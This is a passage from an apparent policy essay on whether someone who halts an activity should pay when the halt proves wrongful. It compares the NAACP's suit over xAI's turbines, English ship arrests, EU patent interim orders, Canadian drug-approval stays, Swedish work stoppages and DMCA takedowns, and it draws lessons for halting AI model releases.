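| **14 April** | It sues, sixty days later | 33 |
| **6 May** | It asks for a preliminary injunction | 33 |
| **June** | The US government asks the court to dismiss the case | 57 |
| **July** | xAI agrees with the state to remove its temporary turbines | 69 |

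The first three counts come from the NAACP, and the fourth comes from court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The last is the number of turbines xAI promised to remove, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026). xAI added six more turbines during the notice period, which is meant to give a company time to comply.

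xAI asked Judge Debra Brown to throw the case out, and she refused on 30 October. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that Brown rejected the claim that the turbines were exempt as "mobile sources". She accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise, but held that its opinion did not bind the court. She has yet to decide whether xAI broke the law.

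The state's letter matters for compensation even if it is no defence. A company that asked the regulator first and got a written answer has a better claim to be repaid for a halt than one that acted without asking. It might fairly ask the state to pay part of the compensation, since the state gave the advice.

### A government that takes the developer's side

In June the US Department of Justice asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it permanently. According to the law firm Mitchell Williams, the department's two main arguments were that a shutdown would cut off power for AI that supports military operations and that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, a briefing from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls the claimed power to end a citizen suit novel. The Clean Air Act blocks a private suit when the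 government is prosecuting the violation itself, but here the government wanted to end the suit without prosecuting anyone.

Brown let the government join the case in October but denied it the power to end the suit, as The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports. She later reasoned that citizen plaintiffs sue on their own behalf and so do not exercise the government's powers. On 23 October the government asked her to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

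If the government eventually wins this argument, outsiders will have the least protection against developers whose models the government uses. Military need is a legitimate reason to refuse or delay a halt, but a judge can already consider it as part of the balance of hardships and the public interest. An official veto would prevent the judge from weighing military need against anything else.

### Whether anything stopped

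The NAACP wants the turbines off until xAI has permits and pollution controls for them. xAI told an appeals court in October that such an order would in effect shut Grok down and cost "billions of dollars". It also disputes the health claims, pointing out that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. The NAACP has asked for no bond, or a nominal one. With a bond that small, xAI would recover almost none of its loss if it won after a halt and its estimate is even roughly right.

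Without an injunction, the main threat to xAI is the fine, which Stan puts at up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A year-long violation would cost at most about $45 million. If the court treated each of 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. A developer that expected to lose billions by switching off might rationally keep running and pay either sum. The fine then works like Rule 2, except that the Treasury collects the money and the neighbours get cleaner air only if the fine is large enough to change the company's behaviour.

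In May the NAACP's lawyers expected a ruling on the injunction within about six weeks, according to the Mississippi Free Press. By late November Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups behind the suit, still listed no such ruling in the updates on its page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, and no court appears to have made xAI turn off any turbines.

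Some turbines have stopped anyway. The company said it had shut down 11 by the end of August (Bennett 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*), and a state order now sets a retirement date for each of the rest. The lawsuit may have encouraged that agreement with the state. But xAI already planned to replace the temporary turbines with a permanent plant, expected in early 2027 according to June court documents reported by Our Tupelo. The state had approved permits for that plant in March, before the NAACP sued.

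Even a complete victory would do little for someone worried about Grok itself. The Clean Air Act regulates the turbines' emissions, so xAI could satisfy the court by fitting pollution controls and getting permits, or by finding cleaner power. It could then keep running any model it chose at the data centre.

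## Wrongful arrest of ships and seizure of goods

The NAACP was still waiting for a ruling on xAI's turbines more than six months after asking for one. By contrast, a creditor can get a same-day warrant to arrest, or legally detain, a ship in an English port without having to persuade a judge. If the creditor's claim later fails, the shipowner usually gets nothing for the lost time.

The Court of Appeal's *Stallion Eight Shipping Co. S.A. v NatWest Markets Plc* (2018) sets out the procedure. The creditor files two forms. The first describes the claim, names the ship and includes a signed statement that the contents are true. In the second, the creditor asks the Admiralty Marshal, a court officer, to arrest the ship and commits to paying the Marshal's expenses. If the forms are in order, the court must issue the warrant without first hearing from the owner. The creditor has no duty to point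 out weaknesses in its own case. The Marshal then detains the ship.

The owner can usually get the ship back by offering other security in its place. The creditor wants to be paid, so a guarantee covering the claim, interest and costs protects the creditor about as well as the ship did. P&I clubs, which are mutual insurers run by shipowners, routinely write such guarantees, often before any arrest. In 2017 claimants began 165 cases in the English Admiralty Court but arrested only ten ships, and the court sold three.

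### The wrong ship

The rule on compensation comes from a case of mistaken identity, *Xenos v Aldersley (The Evangelismos)*, decided in 1858. A ship had damaged another in a collision and got away. The damaged ship's owners saw a similar-looking vessel in port and had it arrested. Its foreign owner had no funds in England, so the ship stayed under arrest for some months before he could get it released on bail.

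The plaintiffs lost because they could not show that they had arrested the right ship. But the Privy Council, then the highest court for such appeals, agreed that they owed no damages for the arrest. An owner could recover only if the claimant had acted in bad faith, or with negligence so gross that it implied malice. The test, quoted in Harris (2019), is whether the claimant sued with "so little colour, or so little foundation" that a court should infer malice.

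Owners do sometimes meet this test. In 2008, Singapore's Court of Appeal awarded damages against banks that had arrested a ship in Singapore after a court in Togo ordered the release of its sister ship. The dispute was over a cargo of rice.

Protecting claimants made sense in 1858 because they began a lawsuit by arresting the ship. Making them pay damages for every failed arrest would have meant charging them simply for suing and losing. Reforms between 1873 and 1883 let claimants sue without an arrest, but the rule on damages stayed the same.

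### The Alkyon

The Court of Appeal's 2018 case concerned a cargo ship called the Alkyon. NatWest had lent its owner $15.7 million, and the ship had to be worth at least 125 percent of the debt. In March 2018 the bank put the figure at 112 percent and asked for another $1.75 million in security. The owner replied with higher valuations. In June the bank demanded the whole loan back and got a warrant the same day. The Marshal arrested the ship when it reached the Tyne eleven days later.

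The Alkyon was the owner's only asset. Its P&I insurance did not cover disputes over loans, so the usual guarantee was unavailable. The owner asked the court to release the ship unless the bank promised to pay for the lost trade if its claim failed. Both the High Court and the Court of Appeal refused, although English judges normally require that promise from anyone who gets a preliminary injunction.

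The owner estimated its lost profit at $3,500 to $4,000 a day. If the ship stayed under arrest from June until the appeal judgment in December, the total loss would be between $590,000 and $670,000. The bank was claiming about $13.5 million, so the promise would probably not have deterred it.

The judges were more worried about crew members and small suppliers. Suppose a sailor is owed $10,000 and has a 90 percent chance of winning. If the arrest lasts thirty days and costs the owner $4,000 a day, the sailor has a one in ten chance of owing the owner $120,000. The expected bill is $12,000, more than the $9,000 the sailor can expect to win, so a sailor with a very good claim would let the ship leave.

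### Arguments over a stricter rule

Bernard Eder, an English barrister and later a judge, has campaigned since 1996 to change the rule. He defines a wrongful arrest as one based on a claim that the court later rejects or the claimant abandons. This is the strictest of the three tests for a wrongful halt. He mainly compares ship arrests to freezing orders, which stop defendants from moving their assets out of reach before judgment. Someone who gets a freezing order normally has to promise compensation, and a ship arrest now serves much the same purpose.

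An arrest can also be harsher than a freezing order, which usually allows for ordinary business expenses and covers no more than the amount of the claim. An arrest ties up the whole ship, which may be worth far more than the claim.

Martin Davies, a professor of maritime law at Tulane University, replied in 2013 that Eder's definition would make the stakes "vertiginously high". A claimant with a plausible case can lose because of facts that nobody knew at the time, or because the law was unsettled. Davies added that an arrest stops only one ship, and only until the owner provides security. In his view, long and costly arrests mostly affect insolvent or nearly insolvent owners, whose creditors need the most protection.

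Davies also said nobody had found a plausible middle ground. Eder proposed the promise of compensation, since a judge could still decide not to enforce it. The Court of Appeal thought the risk of enforcement would deter claimants anyway. It accepted that the original reason for the 1858 rule had gone, and said courts could change their practice on releasing ships if they first learned how the change would affect the shipping industry. But it saw no sign that the industry wanted a change.

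Australia had adopted a middle position in 1988. Its Admiralty Act allows damages when a claimant arrests a ship "unreasonably and without good cause". This is close to the reasonable-grounds test, and it protects the claimant Davies had in mind, who had a sensible case but lost. English procedure contains another compromise. An owner can promise in advance to provide security and register a caution against arrest. If someone arrests the ship anyway, the court can order compensation.

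Davies's point about security is persuasive for ships but much weaker for AI. A creditor who arrests a ship only wants money, so a guarantee can replace the ship. A laboratory that halts the Monday release wants the weights kept off the internet, and no guarantee from the company can replace that. The company would have to wait until someone decided whether the release was dangerous. Denying the company compensation would therefore be harder to justify than denying it to a shipowner for the few days it takes to get a letter from an insurer.

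Countries' rules on wrongful ship arrest vary widely. Aleka Sheppard, who chaired an international working group on the subject, collected answers from maritime lawyers' associations in 38 countries in 2018. Nine countries made the claimant strictly liable, ten required negligence, and fourteen required some other kind of culpable conduct. Eleven required the claimant to provide security for the owner's loss, and thirteen left that to the judge. The group met again in May 2026, according to a circular from the shipping association ICS (2026).

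### American seizures without notice

American law allows some seizures without warning, but a judge has to approve each one and the applicant has to put up security. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, allows them for counterfeit goods, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a similar procedure for stolen trade secrets. A warning could defeat the purpose of either kind of seizure, because a seller can hide fake handbags and a former employee can copy a file in seconds.

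The trade-secret procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings*, requires "extraordinary circumstances" and eight separate findings. The judge must find, among other things, that:

- the target would evade an ordinary court order, and would hide or destroy the material if warned;
- the applicant will suffer immediate and irreparable injury without the seizure, and is likely to prove that the target took the secret improperly;
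- the harm to the applicant outweighs the harm to the target's legitimate interests, and substantially outweighs any harm to third parties.

The seizure must be as narrow as possible. Federal officers carry it out, and the applicant may not take part. The court keeps the material, so a company cannot use the procedure to read a rival's files. The judge must hold a hearing within seven days, unless those affected agree to another date. At the hearing, the applicant must prove its case for the seizure with the target present. If the applicant fails, the judge lifts or changes the order.

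The Lanham Act similarly requires security and specific facts showing that a lesser order would be inadequate. Its rules on compensation apply to both kinds of seizure. LexBlog's *Law Enforcement Can Seize Stolen Trade Secrets* (2016) explains that victims of wrongful seizure can claim lost profits, the cost of materials, damage to goodwill, lawyers' fees and punitive damages. Punitive damages are for seizures sought in bad faith, so an applicant who acted in good faith can still owe ordinary damages. Neither statute defines "wrongful", so judges must decide whether a seizure is wrongful just because the applicant loses the case.

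Unusually, the trade-secret statute lets anyone who suffers damage from a wrongful or excessive seizure sue the applicant, and the security the applicant posts does not limit what third parties can recover. An injunction bond under Rule 65(c), by contrast, usually caps what even the defendant can recover. A similar clause in an AI statute would let users of free models claim compensation for a needless halt. It could also expose the outsider to claims from thousands of businesses, so the clause would probably need to cap damages.

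There is little documentation of how often judges order these seizures. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures Five Years After the Enactment of the Defend Trade* (2021) calls the trade-secret provision the act's most controversial and advises applicants to stress any computer skills that would help the target hide or spread the evidence. The eight findings probably keep such seizures rare, since a judge must refuse one whenever an ordinary injunction would work. Even a full count of seizures would not show how many justified requests judges had turned down, or how many companies never applied because they feared having to pay damages.

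### Paying without fault

Under section 945 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, someone who gets an interim order that proves to have been unjustified from the start must compensate the other side, even if they acted carefully. The rule applies to interim orders generally, so it would also cover an order like the one a consumer group sought in Cologne against Meta's AI training.

A reader's comment below Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU judgment of 11 January 2024 in Gilead v. Mylan* (2024) gives the usual justification. A full German lawsuit takes one to two years to reach a first judgment. An applicant who doesn't want to wait can get an interim order on weaker proof, but should accept the risk that comes with it.

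European Union law is less definite. A 2004 directive on intellectual property requires that courts be able to award "appropriate compensation" when an interim order turns out to have had no basis. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted this requirement twice, with a different emphasis each time.

In the CJEU case *Bayer v Richter Gedeon* (2019), Richter and Exeltis had begun selling contraceptives in Hungary while Bayer's patent application was pending. Bayer got its patent in October 2010 and, on its second attempt, an order that took the products off the market in August 2011. An appeal court set the order aside within two months because of procedural defects. The Hungarian authorities later found the patent invalid, and both companies claimed compensation for their losses.

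Hungarian law denied compensation to people who had failed to take reasonable care to avoid their own loss. The CJEU held that EU law allowed this, as long as the judge could consider all the circumstances, including whether Bayer had abused the procedure. The patent's invalidity did not by itself require compensation, because the court reasoned that automatic compensation could discourage patent holders from seeking orders. *Bayer v. Richter* (2019), a post on the law blog Comparative Patent Remedies, asked whether this was the court's worst decision ever, but conceded that the question was a bit harsh.

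The second case was about a generic HIV drug. Mylan had won contracts to supply it to two Finnish health districts. Gilead asked a court to stop the sales, relying on a certificate that extended its patent protection, and the court did so in December 2017. Finland's supreme court lifted the order almost sixteen months later, and the certificate was then found invalid. Mylan claimed about €2.4 million under a Finnish rule that, like the German one, does not require fault.

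In *Mylan AB v Gilead Sciences Finland Oy* (2024), the CJEU accepted the Finnish rule of strict liability. It reasoned that a company takes a risk when it sells a product that may infringe a patent, and so does a patent holder who stops the sale before trial. Since Gilead could get its order without finally proving infringement, Mylan should not have to prove that Gilead was at fault. The court thought any deterrent effect on patent holders was tolerable because a Finnish court could reduce the damages, for example if Mylan had contributed to its own loss.

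Miquel Montaña, who wrote the Wolters Kluwer post, objects that each country can now set its own rule. He suggests that patent holders may take their cases to courts without strict liability, or to Europe's Unified Patent Court, whose rules provide only that it "may order" compensation. He also argues that an application can be justified when it is made even if the patent is later found invalid. Belgian courts had already required fault because strict liability could discourage applicants, according to Mondaq's *CJEU allows strict liability when enforcing provisional measures for IP infringement*.

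Strict liability is easier to justify for a patent holder or a rival AI company than for a nonprofit laboratory. Gilead, for example, stood to protect its own sales by keeping Mylan out of the market, whether or not its certificate was valid.

### Fewer halts, or better ones

From the most lenient rule for the stopper to the strictest, the regimes run roughly as follows:

| Regime | What the stopper needs first | When the stopper pays |
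|---|---|---|
| **English ship arrest** | Two forms in order | Bad faith or gross negligence |
| **Australian ship arrest** | An arrest warrant | The arrest was unreasonable and without good cause |
| **Belgian patent orders** | A judge's interim order | Fault |
| **American seizures** | A judge's detailed findings, and security | The seizure was "wrongful", which the statutes do not define |
| **Finnish interim orders** | A judge's interim order | The order proves unnecessary, though the judge may reduce the sum |
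| **German interim orders** | A judge's interim order | The order proves unjustified from the start |

The best evidence that liability affects the number of halts comes from where creditors choose to arrest ships. *Stallion Eight Shipping Co. S.A. v Natwest Markets Plc*, a briefing by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, lists the risk of paying for a wrongful arrest among the factors in that choice. A law-journal note, *Damages for the Wrongful Arrest of a Vessel*, says the 1858 rule drew many maritime claimants to common-law courts such as England's. But a creditor who avoids a port with strict liability may wait for the ship to reach a more lenient one, so these choices do not show how many arrests strict liability prevents altogether, or whether the claims behind them were good.

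England's ten ship arrests in 2017 are also hard to interpret, because a threat of arrest is often enough to get security from the owner. The count leaves out owners who gave security against weak claims, so it is limited evidence that a lenient rule does not lead to many halts.

Even less is known about the quality of the claims behind arrests. Researchers would need to compare how often those claims failed in countries with different rules but similar shipping. Disputes that settle after the owner provides security would be missing from that comparison because they produce no judgment. The CJEU worried about deterrence in its 2019 ruling and played it down in its 2024 ruling, but cited no figures in either.

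In theory, the three tests should differ in how they affect creditors' care and the number of arrests they make. Suppose a mistaken arrest costs the owner 100, and a creditor who doesn't check first has a 20 percent chance of making a mistake. A check that costs 5 reduces that chance to 5 percent, and a court would call skipping it unreasonable but not grossly negligent.

| Test | Does the creditor check? | Creditor's average cost | Owner's average uncompensated loss |
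|---|---|---|---|
| **Bad faith or gross negligence** | No | 0 | 20 |
| **Reasonable grounds** | Yes | 5 | 5 |
| **Strict liability** | Yes | 10 | 0 |

Creditors take the same care under the reasonable-grounds test and strict liability, because under either one they would face an average bill of 20 for skipping the check. But they make more arrests under the reasonable-grounds test. A creditor who would gain 7 from an arrest, for example, goes ahead under that test but not under strict liability. If 7 is the arrest's whole benefit, strict liability gives the better result, because the check and the remaining mistakes cost 10 in total.

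The result changes if a laboratory halts a dangerous model and the halt is worth 70 in total but only 7 to the laboratory. Strict liability would then prevent the halt and lose a net benefit of 60. The reasonable-grounds test would allow the halt and still give the laboratory a reason to check its evidence, though the developer would bear an average loss of 5 unless someone else paid.

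## Drug approvals in Canada and the United States: the same automatic halt with and without compensation

Generic drugs come close to allowing a comparison of halts with and without compensation, which ship arrests do not. In both Canada and the United States, a company with a patent on a medicine can delay a cheaper copy by suing its maker in time. This automatic stay does not need a judge's approval. If the patent holder loses, Canadian law makes it pay for the delay, but the American statute does not.

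The American procedure dates from 1984. According to *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration*, a 2002 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, a patent holder first lists its patents in a register called the Orange Book. A generic firm that wants to sell before those patents expire must notify the patent holder that it considers them invalid or not infringed. The patent holder then has 45 days to sue. If it does, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cannot approve the generic until the patents expire, a court rules for the generic firm, or 30 months have passed since the notice, whichever comes first.

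The Government of Canada's *Patented Medicines (Notice of Compliance) Regulations* (1993) set out a very similar procedure. The patent holder again has 45 days to sue. If it sues, the Minister of Health must withhold approval for up to 24 months. The main difference is section 8, which sets the strictest test for a wrongful halt. A patent holder that loses, drops its suit, or wins but has the ruling reversed on appeal must compensate the generic firm for its loss.

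The patent holder is liable only from the date the minister would otherwise have approved the drug, so it does not pay for time the drug would have spent under review anyway. A judge can adjust the award if either side delayed the case. The generic firm cannot claim against the government.

Under the current rules, a patent holder can also give up the halt and still sue, in which case it owes no compensation under section 8.

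### Repeated halts

By the late 1990s, some American patent holders were getting more than one halt against the same generic. They added a patent to the Orange Book after the generic firm had applied for approval, which forced the firm to send a new notice. The patent holder could then sue again and get another 30-month halt. The FDA said it had neither the expertise nor the resources to check whether a patent belonged in the Orange Book, and courts had ruled that generic firms could not sue to have one removed.

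The FTC found eight drugs with repeated halts between 1992 and 2000, six of them since 1998. The extra delay ranged from 4 to 40 months. Courts had ruled on the late patents for four of the drugs, and the patent holder had lost every time.

A single 30-month halt did much less damage because it mostly overlapped with a wait the generic firm faced anyway. When nobody sued, the FDA took about 25.5 months on average to approve this kind of generic, and trial courts took about as long to decide the patent suits. The FTC recommended allowing only one halt per application, covering only patents listed before the generic firm applied, and Congress made that change in 2003. A company with a later patent can still ask a judge for a preliminary injunction.

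Congress thus limited the number of free halts instead of charging for them. Canada introduced a similar limit in 2006, which lets a generic firm ignore any patent added to the register on or after the day the firm applied for approval. Canadian patent holders already had to pay for wrongful halts, but a case that began in 2005 suggests why payment alone was not enough.

### Pricing a market that never existed

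The case concerned venlafaxine, an antidepressant that Wyeth sold as Effexor XR. Wyeth's patent was due to expire on 10 January 2006, and the generic drug maker Ratiopharm planned to launch its copy then. The government finished reviewing the copy in early December 2005. On 23 December, 18 days before the old patent expired, Wyeth added a new patent to the register. This kept Ratiopharm off the market until 1 August 2007, when an appeal court held that the new patent should never have been on the register.

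Ratiopharm claimed compensation that October. Teva later took over Ratiopharm, and Pfizer took over Wyeth, so the case became *Teva v Pfizer*. Nobody disputed that Pfizer was liable, but it was hard to work out how much Ratiopharm would have earned in a market it had never entered.

Canadian judges do this in five steps, which the Federal Court's *Teva Canada Limited v Pfizer Canada Inc* (2017) sets out in a separate dispute over the pain drug pregabalin. For venlafaxine, the answers were as follows:

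| Step | Answer |
|---|---|
| **How long did the halt last?** | 10 January 2006 to 1 August 2007, almost 19 months |
| **How large was the whole market for the drug?** | 361.5 million capsules |
| **How much of it would generics have taken?** | 248.6 million capsules, or 69 percent |
| **How much of that would Ratiopharm have sold?** | Slightly less than all of it |
| **What profit did it lose?** | C$92.2 million, or about 37 cents a capsule |

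The capsule figures come from the trial judge's findings, as reported in a later Federal Court ruling on venlafaxine, *Teva Canada Limited v Pfizer Canada Inc* (2017). The two companies then agreed on the sum, according to the Federal Court's *Teva Canada Limited v Pfizer Canada Inc* (2014). Interest of C$32.5 million brought the total to about C$124.8 million.

The fourth step made the most difference. Ratiopharm had expected to share the market with other generic firms. But the judge had to assume that Wyeth's new patent delayed every generic firm except Ratiopharm. Ratiopharm would then have been the only generic until December 2006, when Novopharm entered with Wyeth's permission. To estimate how quickly Ratiopharm would have lost customers after that, the judge used the rate at which Novopharm actually lost them when Ratiopharm arrived in 2007.

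A different assumption about competitors can greatly reduce an award. *Sanofi-Aventis Canada Inc. et al. v. Teva Canada Ltd* (2014), a Federal Court of Appeal decision about the blood-pressure drug ramipril, describes a trial judge's finding that Teva would have entered the market at the same time as two other generics. Teva's lost sales came to 147 million capsules, or 39 percent of the generic market. The same share of the venlafaxine market would have been 98 million capsules, and competition would probably have reduced the profit on each one.

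Ratiopharm also had to prove that it could have made the capsules. In 2016 the Federal Court of Appeal set aside the first award because the trial judge had relied partly on second-hand evidence about the factory in India that would have supplied them. The court explained that a claimant must show both what it would have done and what it could have done, because a sincere intention to do something does not prove the ability to do it.

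The trial judge looked at the evidence again and reached the same result. A Ratiopharm executive had spent two weeks at the factory in 2004 and estimated that it could make about a billion capsules a year. Supplying the Canadian market would have taken about 16 percent of that. Ratiopharm had also asked the factory to supply the much larger American market, so the judge inferred that it had spare capacity. He confirmed the award in May 2017, almost ten years after Ratiopharm filed its claim, although Pfizer had already paid.

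A court estimating a developer's losses from the halted release of an AI model would face the same five questions. If the halt lasted three weeks, the court would have a much shorter period to reconstruct, but the fourth question would be harder to answer. One firm's venlafaxine is meant to have the same effect as another's, and the judge could use Novopharm's actual sales figures. AI models differ more from one another, and a developer's rivals may release new models during the halt.

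Losses may also continue after the halt ends, if customers have settled on a rival's product. The Government of Canada's *Patented Medicines (Notice of Compliance) Regulations* (2010), an earlier version of the rules, covered only losses during a defined period. The current section 8 gives a starting date but no end date, which seems to allow claims for the loss of customers who never came back.

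### When delay is worth more than the damages

Wyeth added its late patent even though section 8 was already in force. It may have believed the patent belonged on the register. But a patent holder can profit from a halt even when it expects to lose the case and pay compensation, because it usually earns more on each sale than the generic firm would have.

Suppose a brand-name drug sells for 100 a box and costs 8 to make. In the pregabalin case, Teva argued that its generic would have sold in Quebec for 60 percent of the brand's price, or 54 percent once a second generic arrived. It also argued that it would have given back 20 percent of its price in trade discounts as the only generic, and 30 percent with one competitor. Applying those figures to the example gives these results, rounded to whole numbers:

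| Per box | One generic | Two generics |
|---|---|---|
| **Generic's price** | 60 | 54 |
| **Discount to the pharmacy** | 12 | 16 |
| **Cost of making it** | 8 | 8 |
| **Profit the generic firm loses in a halt** | 40 | 30 |
| **Profit the patent holder makes instead** | 92 | 92 |
| **What the patent holder keeps after paying compensation** | 52 | 62 |

With one generic, the patent holder keeps 52 on each box even if it is certain to lose the case and fully compensates the generic firm. That money comes from patients and insurers, who pay 40 more for the box, and from the pharmacy, which loses its discount of 12. None of them can claim under section 8, which compensates only the generic firm. A second generic makes the problem worse because competition reduces the generic profits that the patent holder has to replace, while the patent holder's own gain stays the same.

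If Wyeth's profits had followed the one-generic pattern, the company would have kept about C$120 million after paying Ratiopharm C$92 million, before interest and legal fees. This figure is only illustrative because the proportions come from a different drug and an invented production cost.

Section 8 can still deter some halts. If the lawsuit cost the patent holder 60 a box, it would gain 32 a box from a hopeless case without compensation but lose 8 with it. Section 8 would have little effect on the best-selling drugs, where legal fees are tiny compared with the profit from delay.

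That profit would disappear if the patent holder had to hand over its whole gain, as Grosskopf and Medina propose for wrongful injunctions. Canadian courts have refused to require this. In a dispute over the osteoporosis drug alendronate, they held that the generic firm Apotex could claim its own lost profits but not the profits Merck had made from the delay. The current text of section 8 likewise provides for relief "by way of damages".

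The same gap in profits can lead the two companies to agree on a delay. In the one-generic example, the patent holder could pay the generic firm 60 a box to stay off the market. The generic firm would earn 20 more than by selling its drug, and the patent holder would still make 32. The FTC brought cases over three drugs, alleging that the patent holder had paid the first generic firm not to enter the market. A halted firm cannot be relied on to defend the public's interest in ending the halt, because it may earn more by accepting payment to stay halted.

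### Comparing the two records

If having to pay compensation discourages weak halts, patent holders should lose less often in Canada, and they seem to. In the American cases that the FTC studied, generic firms won 73 percent of court decisions. For Canada, Smart & Biggar's *PMNOC Regulations eighth year anniversary of major amendments* (2025), a law firm's review, counts about 326 suits between September 2017 and September 2025. Courts decided 33 of them, and generic firms won 16, or 48 percent.

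But the two sets of cases are at least 15 years apart, and the parties had resolved 264 of the 326 Canadian suits before a ruling on the patent. Parties tend to settle when both can see who would win, so the decided cases may not be representative of the rest. The generic firms' success rate also depends on whether one counts suits or rulings, because some rulings covered several suits. Patent holders won 13 of the 20 rulings, which would put the generic firms' rate at only 35 percent.

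The countries differ in other ways that affect who sues. The United States has roughly ten times as many people, so a month's delay there is usually worth far more. Canadian provinces influence generic prices through the lists of drugs their public plans cover. American law gives the first generic firm to challenge a patent 180 days without competition from other generics, which rewards challenges that might not be worth making in Canada.

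Canada's rules also changed in 2017. Before then, the two sides could fight over the halt in one case and over the patent in another. Smart & Biggar's *Amended PMNOC Regulations first anniversary update* explains that the reform ended this double litigation and gave patent holders a right of appeal, which brought Canada closer to the American system. Patent holders now get a full trial on the patent, so they may be more willing to sue than the old record suggests.

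Liability has not stopped Canadian patent holders from suing. Health Canada's *Statistical Report 2023/2024 for the Patented Medicines (Notice of Compliance) Regulations* (2024) records 314 notices from generic firms over five years and 226 suits in response, though one notice can lead to more than one suit. Suits fell from 53 in 2022–23 to 39 in 2023–24 and 33 in 2024–25, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Insights from Health Canada's 2024–2025 Statistical Report on Canadian Pharmaceutical Patent Regime* (2025). Fear of section 8 liability probably doesn't explain the decline, because patent holders had already faced that liability for decades.

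No court has yet awarded compensation under the 2017 version of section 8. The last pending claim, over the multiple sclerosis drug fampridine, was due for trial in February 2026, but Smart & Biggar's *2025 Highlights In Canadian Life Sciences IP And Regulatory Law* (2026) reports that the generic firm Pharmascience dropped it in December 2025. Wrongful halts still happened, since patent holders lost 16 of the decided suits. A patent holder can also be liable if it drops a suit, so many of the settlements probably included payment for the delay or an earlier launch date instead.

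## Stops that cost the stopper nothing: Swedish safety representatives and copyright takedowns

Canadian patent holders keep halting generic drugs even though they must pay when they lose. In Sweden, a safety representative, who is an ordinary employee, can stop dangerous work without asking a judge and owes nothing if the danger turns out not to exist, yet such stops seem rare. American copyright law also lets people have material taken off the internet at almost no risk to themselves, and they do so on an enormous scale, often carelessly. Neither group expects to pay for mistakes, so something else must explain why they use their power so differently.

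### How a Swedish representative stops work

Swedish workplaces with at least five regular employees must have a safety representative. According to *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report by the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket), the union with a collective agreement at the workplace almost always appoints the representative, normally for three years. If there is no such union, the employees choose. The representative does this work alongside their usual job.

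Some safety representatives come from outside the firm. According to *IF Metall backar om portade skyddsombud* (Daver, 2026), about 1,500 regional representatives cover workplaces that have no local one. In one case before Sweden's Labour Court, Arbetsdomstolen, the regional representative worked for the union, not the company whose safety they were checking.

Chapter 6, section 7 of Sweden's Work Environment Act, *Arbetsmiljölag (1977:1160)*, gives safety representatives the power to stop work. A representative at a paper mill might use it after finding a machine running without its guard.

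1. The representative must judge that the work poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health.
2. They ask the employer to fix the problem. If the employer does so at once, there is no stop.
3. Otherwise the representative orders the work to stop, and it stops.
4. The Authority then decides whether the danger justifies a ban. Until it does, or until the employer removes the danger, nobody may do the work.

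On a standard form from the paper workers' union, Pappers (2024), the representative suggests a remedy and records whether they spoke to the managers first, what the managers thought, and why. A manager signs the form to confirm receipt. The form also states that the stop applies even if the employer does the job personally. It takes a few minutes to fill in, but it gives the inspector a written account of the disagreement.

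Section 7 frees the representative from liability for any damage the stop causes, whether or not the Authority agrees with them. This protection covers only stops made under that section, so a representative who halted work purely to win a pay dispute might not be protected. Ordinarily, the employer bears the cost of the lost production.

LO, the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, advises that an employer who obstructs a safety representative breaks the act and must itself pay compensation. In the Labour Court case, the union argued that the company should pay both the union and the representative for being slow to supply details of its workplaces.

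A mistaken stop can still cost the representative's colleagues money. LO cites two Labour Court rulings from 1979, under which idle employees keep their full pay as long as the representative had good grounds for the stop. If the grounds were poor, the employees may lose that protection. The representative would not have to compensate them, but would still have to work alongside them.

American workers have less power than Swedish safety representatives. Perez notes that they may refuse a task they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, and that any employee at a California refinery may recommend a shutdown, though only the qualified operator may order one. Even a federal safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to order it. In Sweden, a safety representative can halt the work before any official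 has looked at it.

### How often they do it

In October 2026, *Över 1 000 strider om skyddsombudsstopp*, an article in the labour-movement newspaper Aktuellt i Politiken, reported that employers had asked the Authority to lift a stop more than 1,000 times over a period of years. The Authority's report gives a total of about 96,000 safety representatives, added up from union figures. Even if all the requests fell within two years, there would be roughly 500 a year, or one for every 190 representatives, and the annual rate would be lower over a longer period.

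This figure counts only contested stops. An employer who refits the guard within the hour has no reason to involve the Authority, so the true number of stops is higher. The count also doesn't show how often the Authority sided with the representative. A thousand mostly groundless stops would be a poor record, even if that is a small number for a country of Sweden's size. The figure is good evidence that representatives do not routinely halt work, but much weaker evidence that they use good judgment when they do.

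A low number of stops might also mean that representatives let dangerous work continue. The count alone can't show whether they are restrained or timid, so someone would have to examine serious accidents and check whether a representative had known of the danger beforehand and done nothing.

### Taking material off the internet

Under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998, a website that hosts other people's uploads can avoid paying damages for copyright violations in those uploads if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. The complaint, or takedown notice, must identify the work and the offending material, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender pays no fee and needs no lawyer. The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be authorised to act for the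 copyright owner, not to the claim of infringement.

The website decides whether to remove the material, but ignoring a valid notice could expose it to damages of up to $150,000 for each work. Removing a lawful video costs it next to nothing, and the statute protects it from liability to the uploader if it acted in good faith, so most websites have good reason to remove the material first.

The uploader can object by sending a counter-notice. The website must then restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the person who sent the takedown notice sues first. This is faster than a typical lawsuit, but a video about an election the following week would stay down until after the vote.

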